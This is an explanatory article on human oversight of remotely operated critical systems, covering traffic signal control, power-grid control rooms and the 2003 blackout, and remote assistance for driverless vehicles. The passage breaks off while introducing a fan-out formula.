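# Human oversight of critical systems operated remotely through AI

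## What does it mean to run a critical system from a distance through AI?

Remote operation means running a physical or financial system from another place, through a network and a screen. Electricity dispatchers switch power lines they never visit, process operators run plants from control rooms, and traders supervise programs that buy and sell in distant data centres. Surgeons have operated on patients in other cities, and driverless taxi companies employ people who help the cars from an office. People have used software to run such systems for decades. Some of that software is now artificial intelligence (AI), which in these settings mostly means software trained on data, whereas older automation follows rules written by engineers.

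A system is critical when its failure can kill or injure people, cut off a service that many others depend on, or cause financial losses well beyond the firm responsible. The speed of the harm matters as well as its size. Nobody can undo an explosion or a severed artery, so a person or a device has to act before the harm occurs, whereas staff can repair the damage after a billing system breaks down for a day. Remote operation is difficult because operators have to intervene in time from a distance.

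### One loop, from sensor to actuator

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) traced the path information takes between a driverless car and the person who helps it in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. Suppose the car has stopped behind an object its software cannot identify. Cameras and laser sensors record the street. The raw data are too large to send, so a computer in the car encodes them, perhaps after stitching several camera views into one, and transmits them over a wireless network. Software at the control centre decodes the stream, adapts it for display and shows it on a monitor.

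The operator looks at the picture, works out what the object is and decides what the car should do. They enter the decision with a mouse, buttons or a steering wheel. Software then translates this input, for example by joining points the operator clicked on the road into a path. The command travels back over the network to the car's computer, which decodes it and turns it into speeds and steering angles for the actuators, the parts that move the steering, throttle and brakes. The cameras record the changed scene, and the loop starts again.

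A plant has the same loop, with a level gauge, for example, in place of the camera and a motorised valve in place of the brakes. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers that sense and control physical processes. In financial trading, the sensor is a price feed and the actuator is a connection that delivers orders to an exchange.

Each stage takes time. Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect. Each of these is a one-way delay, and a round-trip figure covers both, so a latency figure that doesn't specify which it measures can be misread by a factor of two. The operator also loses information that a person on site would have without trying. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, described how easily people who work through video, with no peripheral vision and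 poor depth perception, lose track of a remote arm's position and speed.

### Where AI enters the loop

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. AI can do any of them. When it acquires and analyses information, it filters what the operator sees, for example by ranking alarms or choosing which of several hundred street cameras to show. When it selects an action, it may only recommend it, and a person still has to approve. When it also carries out the action, the person watches a system that is already acting.

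Older automation does all of this too. A float switch, for example, stops a pump when a tank is full without any AI. A trained model changes how failures come about. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that outputs can be probabilistic and hard to explain, and that performance can decline after installation as conditions move away from those in the training data (model drift). A float switch tends to fail in ways that a maintenance engineer can list in advance, whereas a vision model may work for months and then misread one unusual junction.

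The AI's role in filtering information deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because an operator can reject a bad recommendation only if the screen still shows the evidence against it. Shi and colleagues distinguish two arrangements for remote driving. In the first, the car's software and the remote person perceive the street independently. In the second, the person works with the objects that the software has detected, so an object it failed to detect is not marked on the screen, and the person has to find it unaided.

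### Ways of sharing the work

Around 1945 Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements inside a sealed chamber, so that people could handle radioactive material from outside. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window, so the operator no longer had to be beside the chamber. This kind of control, in which a person directly commands each movement, is called teleoperation.

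Teleoperation works well when operators can see the results of their hand movements without noticeable delay. Sheridan recounts that by 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that operators could cope with delay by making a small move, waiting to see the result, and moving again. The experiments also showed that continuously feeding the delayed forces back to the operator's hand made the system unstable. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth would wait at least 2.6 seconds to see the effect of any movement there.

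To get round this, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer in the remote unit, letting it make limited decisions of its own, and having people supervise it from home base. This was the origin of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits and steps in when needed, while a machine does the continuous control. For example, a supervisor might order a distant arm to unscrew a nut. The arm's computer then repeatedly turns the nut, pulls on it and checks the resistance until it comes free, without the supervisor having to send each small correction.

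The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a human boss and a subordinate. In Sheridan's description, the person passes down goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to underwater vehicles. Besides helping with communication delay, a computer at the site can react faster than any distant person when an arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds. A single command station can also supervise many machines, which can reduce wage costs. This arrangement changes the operator's job too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and less practice at handling them.

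Researchers define "teleoperation" differently. Sheridan counted supervised robots as a form of teleoperation, and Shi and colleagues treat "teleoperation" and "remote operation" as synonyms. The narrow sense, direct command of each movement, is more useful because it marks one end of a range. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) describes the range from direct control without any automated help to supervisory control, where the user gives very general commands and the robot needs substantial intelligence of its own.

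Remote assistance is a more recent arrangement. The machine keeps control, and its software requests advice or confirmation from a distant person when its confidence is low. For vehicles, Shi and colleagues distinguish assistance from remote driving by where the car's software uses the person's input. If the software uses it only to perceive the scene or plan a path, the car is still driving and the person is assisting. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving remotely, which is teleoperation. An operator could therefore turn a steering wheel and still be assisting, if the movement only indicates "I would go round this" and the software uses it as information about the object. The distinction matters in practice because a remote assistant who declares an area drivable can send the car where its own software would not have gone, and its collision avoidance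 may no longer be reliable there.

In the most automated arrangement, people set limits beforehand and the software runs without human approval. It alerts someone only when a limit is near or something looks unusual. The following table gives one typical system for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Typical system | What the machine does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
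| Teleoperation | Surgical robot | Reproduces hand movements with small instruments | Commands every movement | The instruments stay still |
| Supervisory control | Power grid | Adjusts generators and disconnects faulty lines | Sets targets, switches equipment, steps in | Automatic control continues |
| Remote assistance | Robotaxi | Drives, and sends a request when unsure | Answers the request | The car waits or stops |
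| Human for exceptions only | Trading algorithm | Chooses and sends orders | Sets limits, responds to alerts | Orders continue up to the limits |

The last column matters because surgery stops when the surgeon looks away, but automated trading continues when the trader is not watching. Trading firms therefore need a kill switch, a control that immediately stops an automated system's activity, such as by cancelling all its open orders. The categories do not indicate how much AI a system uses. Conventional surgical robots reproduce a surgeon's movements without AI, much of a grid's automatic control follows fixed rules, a robotaxi depends on trained models throughout, and a trading algorithm may use fixed rules or trained models. A system can also move between rows within minutes, as when a remote assistant takes over driving a robotaxi.

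### What human oversight means

Remote operation describes where people sit and how they act, while human oversight is a job that some of them have. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the work to somebody and trained them for it, so a person who happens to be in the room is not an overseer. A surgeon whose console contains no AI is not one either, because she is only operating a machine. One person can both use an AI and oversee it, as a radiologist does when she reads scans with an AI tool, checks its findings and overrules the wrong ones.

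Oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continually checking the system's behaviour and outputs against some standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting when monitoring reveals a risk, by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision upwards or having the system retrained. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that action is due and enough control to carry it out. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a second control loop around the first. Besides the person at the screen, they include developers and compliance officers, whose longer-term oversight often draws on data gathered over days or weeks.

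They measure success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and they set out three aims in rising order of difficulty. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. Error detection is harder because the AI may be wrong without any sign of trouble, so the overseer has to notice the error unprompted and decide whether to override.

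The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person and the AI perform better together than either could alone. This requires the overseer to correct the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Suppose an AI makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions. An overseer who corrects 3 of them but overturns 4 correct decisions leaves 6 mistakes, one more than the AI made alone. A record of errors caught is therefore weak evidence of good oversight unless somebody also counts the errors that people introduced.

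### The time budget

Even a skilled and attentive overseer is useless if the correction arrives late. A simple sum shows whether it can arrive in time:

delay of the picture + time to notice + time to understand and decide + delay of the command + time for the command to take effect < time until harm can no longer be prevented

The clock starts on both sides when the trouble begins. The two delays are one-way, and together they make up the round-trip latency.

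In this example, a storage tank will overflow in ten minutes because an inlet valve has stayed open. The operator is in another town and can close the valve remotely. The figures below are invented but plausible. One column assumes a quiet shift and the other an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them.

| Stage | Quiet shift | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the picture | 5 s | 5 s |
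| Time to notice | 2 min | 5 min |
| Time to understand and decide | 4 min | 4 min |
| Delay of the command | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time for the valve to close | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Total | 7 min 40 s | 10 min 40 s |
| Margin before overflow | 2 min 20 s | 40 s too late |

The operator has 8 minutes 25 seconds from the start of the trouble to send the command, rather than the full ten minutes, because the valve is slow and transmission takes a short time. A perfect network would add only ten seconds, while a clearer alarm could save minutes. AI might help by predicting the overflow from the rate of inflow before the level looks abnormal, but it might equally delay the response if the operator has to work out whether to believe the prediction.

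Nuclear engineers have long reasoned this way. An analysis published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used simulated reactor accidents to find the latest moment an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria. It then compared that with the time the action takes and counted the difference as margin. But people vary in how long they take, and a single figure for "time to decide" hides the slow cases. The NRC has therefore funded work on estimating the probability that an operator will need more time than is available.

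*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) bases its estimate of how long people need to respond on EEMUA 191, an industrial alarm guideline that allows for six high-priority alarms an hour, or ten minutes each. Its lower bound is the two minutes in which the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 decided what to do after birds disabled both engines over New York in 2009. Neither figure is a measured reaction time for remote operators. The first comes from a limit on workload, and the second is one case, with a very experienced crew who were sitting in the aircraft. Still, the figures suggest that a design is relying on luck if it needs a correct response to an unfamiliar problem within a minute. The tank fails the ten-minute guideline even on a quiet shift, so it needs an earlier alarm or an automatic cut-off.

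The first term in the sum can also grow without limit, because a faulty sensor may never show the trouble. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005, the level gauge's float had stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks. According to an accident chart hosted by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the alarms that relied on the gauge were effectively disabled and a separate high-level switch was in the wrong position. A driver who smelled petrol pressed the fire alarm. A cut-off that relied on the same gauge as the operator's screen would not have helped, so automatic protection needs its own sensor.

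Another way to meet the time budget is to put the system in a safe state, a condition that it can enter without human help and in which it does little harm, such as a parked car or a plant that has shut down. Shi and colleagues include a safe stop after a lost connection among the protections that a remotely supported vehicle may need, and a car stopped in a sensible place can wait minutes for an answer. Surgery and a city's electricity supply cannot be paused this way. In fast trading, software can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first alert. People cannot realistically respond in time, so they have to do most of their controlling beforehand, when they set the limits.

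## How are a city's traffic and power run from a control room?

Traffic lights and power grids both run under supervisory control, but failures are far more serious on the grid. A junction that loses contact with its control room can keep running on a stored timetable, but a grid has to stay in balance every second, and a failure in one region can black out the next.

### Traffic lights that adjust themselves

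Traffic lights repeat a cycle, and engineers can vary its length, the share of green time each street gets, and the lag between the start of green at one junction and the next. A fixed-time system takes these values from a timetable based on past traffic counts, while adaptive signal control recalculates them from current traffic.

Wire loops in the road, radar or cameras count the approaching vehicles. Software then predicts how many will reach each stop line in the next few seconds or minutes. A group of cars leaving one junction takes a fairly regular time to reach the next, which makes the prediction easier. The software uses the forecast to choose the signal timings that should cause the least delay or the fewest stops, and sends them to a controller in a roadside cabinet, which switches the lights.

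A formula that the British researcher F. V. Webster published in 1958 gives an idea of the calculation:

best cycle length = (1.5 × lost time + 5 seconds) ÷ (1 − Y)

Lost time is the part of each cycle when nobody moves because the lights are changing. Y measures how full the junction is. It is the traffic arriving on each street divided by the traffic that could pass if the light stayed green, added up over all the streets. Suppose each street has one lane that can pass 1,800 vehicles an hour on continuous green. One street brings 720 vehicles an hour and the other 540, and each cycle loses 10 seconds. Y is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the best cycle lasts about 67 seconds. If traffic on the second street rises by a third, to 720, Y becomes 0.8 and the best cycle lasts 100 seconds. As Y approaches 1, the best cycle length grows without limit. If a junction receives more traffic than it can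 pass, no timing can help, and the only remedy is to keep some vehicles away.

Sydney's SCATS and Britain's SCOOT have adjusted signals to measured traffic without AI since around 1980, using rules that engineers wrote. Newer systems add trained models, which may count vehicles in camera images, forecast traffic or set signal timings. In a conventional installation, the roadside controller still enforces minimum green times and prevents conflicting streets from getting a green light at the same time, whatever commands the central software sends. These limits should prevent a bad model from causing collisions by giving conflicting traffic a green light, though it can still cause traffic jams.

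Operators rarely set individual traffic lights. They use cameras to find out why a queue has formed, because the sensor loops in the road detect standing traffic but not whether the cause is a crash, roadworks or a stadium event. They can then switch the lights to a special plan, clear a route for an ambulance, or send police and repair crews.

### What the claimed improvements are worth

Hangzhou's City Brain, which the technology company Alibaba launched in 2016, is the best-known attempt to manage a city's traffic signals with AI. Alibaba, assessing its own product, reported that traffic in a pilot district moved about 15% faster and that Hangzhou fell from 5th to 57th place among China's most congested cities. The ranking is weak evidence because a city's place also depends on traffic elsewhere, and because Hangzhou was opening metro lines and limiting car use in the same period.

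Tongzhou, a fast-growing district of Beijing, replaced separate fixed-time traffic lights with a coordinated system. *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a case study by Zhang, An and colleagues for a United Nations smart-city initiative, describes how the system changes its method over the day. Off-peak, each junction adapts on its own. As traffic builds up or dies down, the system creates a "green wave" that lets drivers pass three or four junctions after one stop. At peak hours, it adjusts the lights of a whole area together and diverts traffic at the area's edge.

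The case study reports that average speed in the city rose by 15.6% and average travel time on main urban roads fell by 32.5%. A 15.6% rise in speed shortens a given trip by only 13.5%, so the two figures must come from different roads or different hours, but the study does not specify which.

The paper attributes both figures to an analysis of internet data and data from traffic-management equipment, without naming who did the analysis or which months they compared. Two of the four lead authors work for Beijing city bodies. Without a comparison district, nobody can separate the effect of the new signals from that of school holidays, roadworks or a new railway line. The diversion at the edge makes the signals' effect even harder to isolate, because speeds inside an area rise if more drivers queue outside it. A fair test would switch between the old and new timings on alternate weeks and measure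 journeys across the district and its surroundings.

Zhang and colleagues concede that data collection is incomplete and that the system responds inflexibly to special situations. A traffic operator is most useful in those situations, but the study does not describe what Tongzhou's operators do.

### A grid operator's shift

Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match consumption continuously. When consumption exceeds generation, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe. Automatic devices at power stations react within seconds, and central software then adjusts the output of selected plants. Operators correct the remaining deviations with control energy, which is reserve power that suppliers offer at short notice. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article for the Swiss grid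 company Swissgrid, lists wrong weather forecasts, sudden changes at power plants and unusual flows from abroad among the causes of these deviations.

Grid operators have to keep every power line within its limits. Power spreads over all available paths, so when one line disconnects, its load shifts at once to the others. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the software they use. A state estimator combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and flows throughout the grid. Contingency analysis then simulates failures one at a time and lists those that would overload other equipment. At the time of the blackout, North American operators had 30 minutes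 after losing a line to make the grid secure against the next loss.

Grid operators can ask power plants to produce more or less, change the connections in a substation, or postpone maintenance. Their last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. Choosing between these options takes skill. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes how operators mostly explore solutions by hand and check them in a simulator before acting.

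*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes automating the stabilisation that has to happen in milliseconds and requiring human approval before the network is reconfigured. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it fits the time available, since people can't approve actions within milliseconds.

Swissgrid has automated a slower task, choosing which control energy to activate. Its Optimizer at first only recommended what to activate, and operators hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise usage. Between January and May 2025 the company turned the tool into an autopilot that forecasts the need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators now regularly check the results instead of approving actions. Steiner's account comes from the company and includes no figures for errors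 or savings. Steiner also says operators had lacked the time to analyse all the data themselves, so they are unlikely to be re-examining every decision now.

### GridOptions: an adviser for the evening before

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, chose a more cautious design for GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a transmission control room. Congestion occurs when lines would have to carry more power than they safely can. The tool looks for ways to relieve it by changing connections inside substations, where lines meet on metal bars. Opening a switch between two bars splits the substation electrically and reroutes power. This costs almost nothing compared with paying power plants to change their output.

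The difficulty is the number of combinations. With only five settings at each of nine substations, there would be almost two million for every hour of the day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how the first version narrows them down for a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations:

1. A fast approximate calculation finds the load on each line, for every permitted configuration and time step. It does this with all equipment working and again after each possible single failure.
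2. A filter removes configurations that overload lines and favours those that remain usable for many hours.
3. The software links the remaining configurations into possible schedules for the day. Each change has a cost that reflects line loads and the amount of switching, and the software finds the cheapest path. It repeats this with many different weightings, because a schedule with the lowest loads may need a lot of switching.
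4. It selects 20 to 30 schedules that differ from one another, and recalculates them in the full simulator that operators already use.

None of these steps uses a model trained on data. The developers call the method AI because it searches and optimises, and they mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. GridOptions can still fail if the forecast or the grid model is wrong, but it has no trained model that could drift. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the long computing time limits the tool to day-ahead use, and explores trained models as a faster alternative.

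TenneT also simplified the tool before deploying it. Generating new plans every evening would have involved long waits, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. The deployed version tests a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast. The developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. This may miss the best plan for a particular day, but the operators know the plans they are choosing from.

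For each plan, the screen has rows for the highest line load in each hour (with and without a failure), the number of substations to change, and the number of open switches. Yellow and red mark loads above warning thresholds. An operator can open a plan to see which lines are overloaded, then view a drawing of the exact switching actions. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion for several hours. The developers, most of whom work for TenneT, report that simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, but they left a systematic analysis of many congested days to a later article.

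### Eight operators and no bad advice

In a separate study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it at the time, one by one in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69.

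Only three of the eight then used the tool freely on broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. The researchers had chosen two for their excellent results in the first round and the third for doing less well. These three rated usability at 91.7 and workload at zero. As the designers expected, all three first found the overloaded hours, then looked at the lines concerned, compared plans and inspected the switching.

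The study shows that experienced operators can find their way around the screen. The researchers did not compare the operators' decisions with and without the tool, so we don't know whether it improves them. The operators also never faced a poor suggestion, so we don't know whether they would have spotted one. The authors, two of whom worked at TenneT, acknowledge this and note that stress or a heavy workload might change the results. The test was calm and had only three participants, so its workload result of zero is a poor guide to the workload on a stormy night.

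The way TenneT uses GridOptions limits the consequences of an undetected error. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi et al., 2025) classifies the tool as AI assistance under full human control, so a person chooses the plan and carries it out. Much of the switching is still ordered by telephone, and the person receiving the order can question it.

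TenneT would like to bring such tools closer to real time. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to operators think aloud during two control-room sessions. They found that as the moment of action approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but operators have less time to decide. In their proposed design for a sudden failure, the operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes of computing time, then picks a plan. The design has not been tested for performance, and it would give operators much less time to doubt the advice than they have now.

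### Assistants built on language models

Grid control rooms have started using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for paperwork. California ISO, which manages most of California's grid, began a pilot in 2025 with Genie, a product of the software company OATI. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported that the pilot would start with outage management, which means planning and tracking when lines and power plants are out of service. Operators spend many hours reading about outages, and if they overlook a conflict between two of them, the grid can be left without a path it needs to deliver power.

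OATI trained the models behind Genie, the tool in California ISO's pilot, on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. The developers had first held listening sessions with more than 200 staff. Someone involved told Latitude Media that the tool was "not really doing predictions". California ISO planned to evaluate how well it analyses data and operating procedures and streamlines outage work, the American Public Power Association reported. Those tasks do not include opening circuit breakers or ordering power plants to change their output. By 2026, the DISTRIBUTECH conference notice *Here, at last* described Genie's functions as part of the outage management system.

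*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) presents an alarm dashboard from eGridGPT, a US national laboratory project to support operators with language models. The dashboard uses a model installed on the organisation's own premises, so alarm data need not go to an outside company.

These assistants may therefore read, search and explain, while people operate the switches. This division reflects the tasks that grid companies have chosen, not a general rule about what a language model may do in a control room. OATI markets Genie as "agentic", a word for AI that pursues a goal with limited supervision, but what the software can do depends on the permissions the grid company gives it. Read-only access still carries a risk, because a summary that omits one outage can lead an operator to approve another that should have waited.

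### The afternoon the alarms stopped

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion. No AI was involved. FirstEnergy, the Ohio company where the trouble began, used conventional control software installed in 1995.

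The following times, in US Eastern Daylight Time, come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stalls | Operators do not realise that alarms have stopped |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Automatic messages reach the IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
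| 15:05 | A first 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same | No alarm, but callers report disturbances |
| 15:41 | A third line disconnects for good | A minute later, an operator tells IT that something is "seriously sick" |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the wider cascade begins | Operators have not cut any demand |

The backup server failed because the computers transferred the stalled alarm program to it along with everything else. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms stayed frozen, and nobody checked with the operators. Some charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last reading. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds.

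The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct data, and an operator who knew the alarms had failed could have searched the displays for disconnected lines. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the alarm system itself had failed, and no wall map that might have shown the disconnected lines at a glance, so the absence of alarms looked like normal operation.

People outside FirstEnergy noticed the trouble first. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected and come back. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it, and they gave a similar answer when AEP called again at 15:19. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite evidence against it. The operators also seldom told each other what callers had said, and one of them sat across the hall from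 the others.

MISO, the organisation that monitored reliability across the region, could not provide a second check either, because its state estimator had trouble from 12:15. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the fault and fixed it, but forgot to switch them on again and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the tool then failed because it lacked correct data on another line, and it did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

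FirstEnergy had an hour between the first transmission line failure and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, so network delay did not matter. Its staff took about 40 minutes to recognise a possible emergency. The investigators' modelling indicates that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed at 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy would have struggled to make that cut quickly, because it could disconnect few customers remotely and had no automatic load shedding.

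NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American reliability organisation, blamed the decisions of people and organisations rather than the software bug, which The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) placed in some four million lines of code. The evidence supports NERC. The first three lines failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings because FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath them, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. But the alarm failure hid a manageable problem from the operators. A simple safeguard is to send a regular test signal through the whole alarm chain, with a separate device that sounds if the signal does not arrive. An AI that filters alarms needs the same safeguard, because the screen would also show no alarms if the filter stalled.

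### When services fail together

Sharma and Pursiainen note that failures spread most readily to other services from electricity and communications. Traffic lights, water pumps and mobile phone masts need power, and grid operators need working communications to monitor their substations and send people to them. A long power cut can drain the batteries of the phone network that repair crews rely on. It can also knock out traffic lights, which slows those crews, and strand driverless taxis at the same junctions, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

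Staff in a combined control room can see traffic, ambulances and power cuts together, so they can send help along a clear road. Zhang and colleagues describe how data from several departments in Tongzhou are coming together on a platform that supports all aspects of managing the district. But if the platform fails, several departments at once lose the ability to see what is happening in the city. The departments also compete for the same people, because officers directing traffic at junctions where the signals are out are not available elsewhere.

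The city also loses its fallbacks. In 2003, callers gave FirstEnergy's operators correct information by telephone for more than an hour, although the operators did not act on it. If the phones had depended on the failed servers, the operators would not have received those calls. A backup does not help if the same fault can stop it, as the stalled alarm program stopped FirstEnergy's. A spare control room needs its own power and network connection, and some protection against whatever software fault disabled the first. Local equipment matters just as much, because a junction with a battery and a stored timetable can keep traffic moving for hours while the control room is down.

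## How many driverless vehicles can one remote helper look after?

The number depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each request takes, and whether requests arrive at different times. The robotaxi company Waymo has about 43 cars for each helper on duty, and it reports that a car usually gets an answer within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars needed help at once that some waited in the middle of junctions.

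### What the car sends and what the helper can answer

In early 2026, seven developers of driverless vehicles described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating it. Software in the vehicle starts each exchange. One of Aurora's driverless trucks might request help at an unusual road closure, for example (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), and a Motional vehicle might do so when it meets unfamiliar traffic control where passengers get in and out. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently continue. Some of their requests have little to do with driving, such as requests to check whether the car is empty and clean.

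In a typical exchange described by Motional, the car stops and its software sends the helper a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The helper sees the street through the car's outside cameras and sensors but has no view of the cabin. At Zoox, helpers also hear the sounds the car picks up and can see the software's next planned move. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pickup area. The software then checks the answer against its current sensor data and may carry it out, delay it or reject it. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check can fail, as it did when a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information.

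Waymo's software keeps making driving decisions while a request for help is open, and the company reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a helper replies. If nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck, the truck should do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help.

Stopping is only safe in a suitable place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith argues that regulators should consider how a car behaves while it waits when they classify it. On the industry's standard scale, a level 4 car can reach a safe condition without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

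### Tesla's staff can drive the car

Tesla lets its helpers do more. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, lock its doors and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it from an office in Austin or Palo Alto. According to Tesla's letter, helpers can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. This is teleoperation, which Tesla says is rare and always brief.

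Tesla says it uses remote driving so that staff can quickly move a badly placed car without waiting for the fire service or a field team to reach it. But a helper who is driving has to watch one car continuously and can't answer requests from others. Video delay also matters much more when someone is steering than when they are approving a plan, and Waymo says this is why it never uses remote driving.

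Waymo has a tool for one rare emergency, when a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained helper can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that on 17 February 2026 the company had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Waymo must employ more than 70 agents, since that figure covers only those on shift. Each agent supports fewer than 43 moving cars on average, because some of the 3,000 are charging or parked. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides in a typical week.

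Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars send requests, which these numbers don't include. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked all seven companies for this figure and none disclosed it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where helpers work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Reply on how often they help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | "Varies" |
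| May Mobility | Michigan | No | Confidential, and could mislead |
| Motional | Nevada | No | Shares by type of problem, no rate |
| Nuro | United States | No | No figure, on security and confidentiality grounds |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | No figure, trade secrets |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Trade secret |
| Zoox | United States | No | No figure |

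Waymo argues that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for judging its software, because the car resolves most of them by itself. That is a reasonable objection to using the number to measure autonomy, but staffing depends on how many requests take up a helper's time and for how long. Waymo already keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could publish these narrower figures. May Mobility objects that companies measure differently, which a common definition would solve.

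Motional came closest to answering. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, which the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew, so the figures do not show whether Motional's cars need less help overall.

Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only company using helpers abroad. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. The office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ and the connection is slower. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local US road rules and retrains them every six months, and that a senior US-based team handles collisions and deals with the police. The extra delay is about a tenth of a second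 each way, which should matter little when an exchange takes several seconds. Unfamiliarity with American roads is a more serious concern, and comparing the error rates of agents in the Philippines and the United States would help to settle it.

Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that the company's practices followed an industry guideline. Waymo says they checked training, daily operations and whether staff were assisting the cars rather than driving them remotely. It doesn't mention a test of what happens when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

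### Fan-out and queues

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run the fan-out, and estimate it with a simple formula:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

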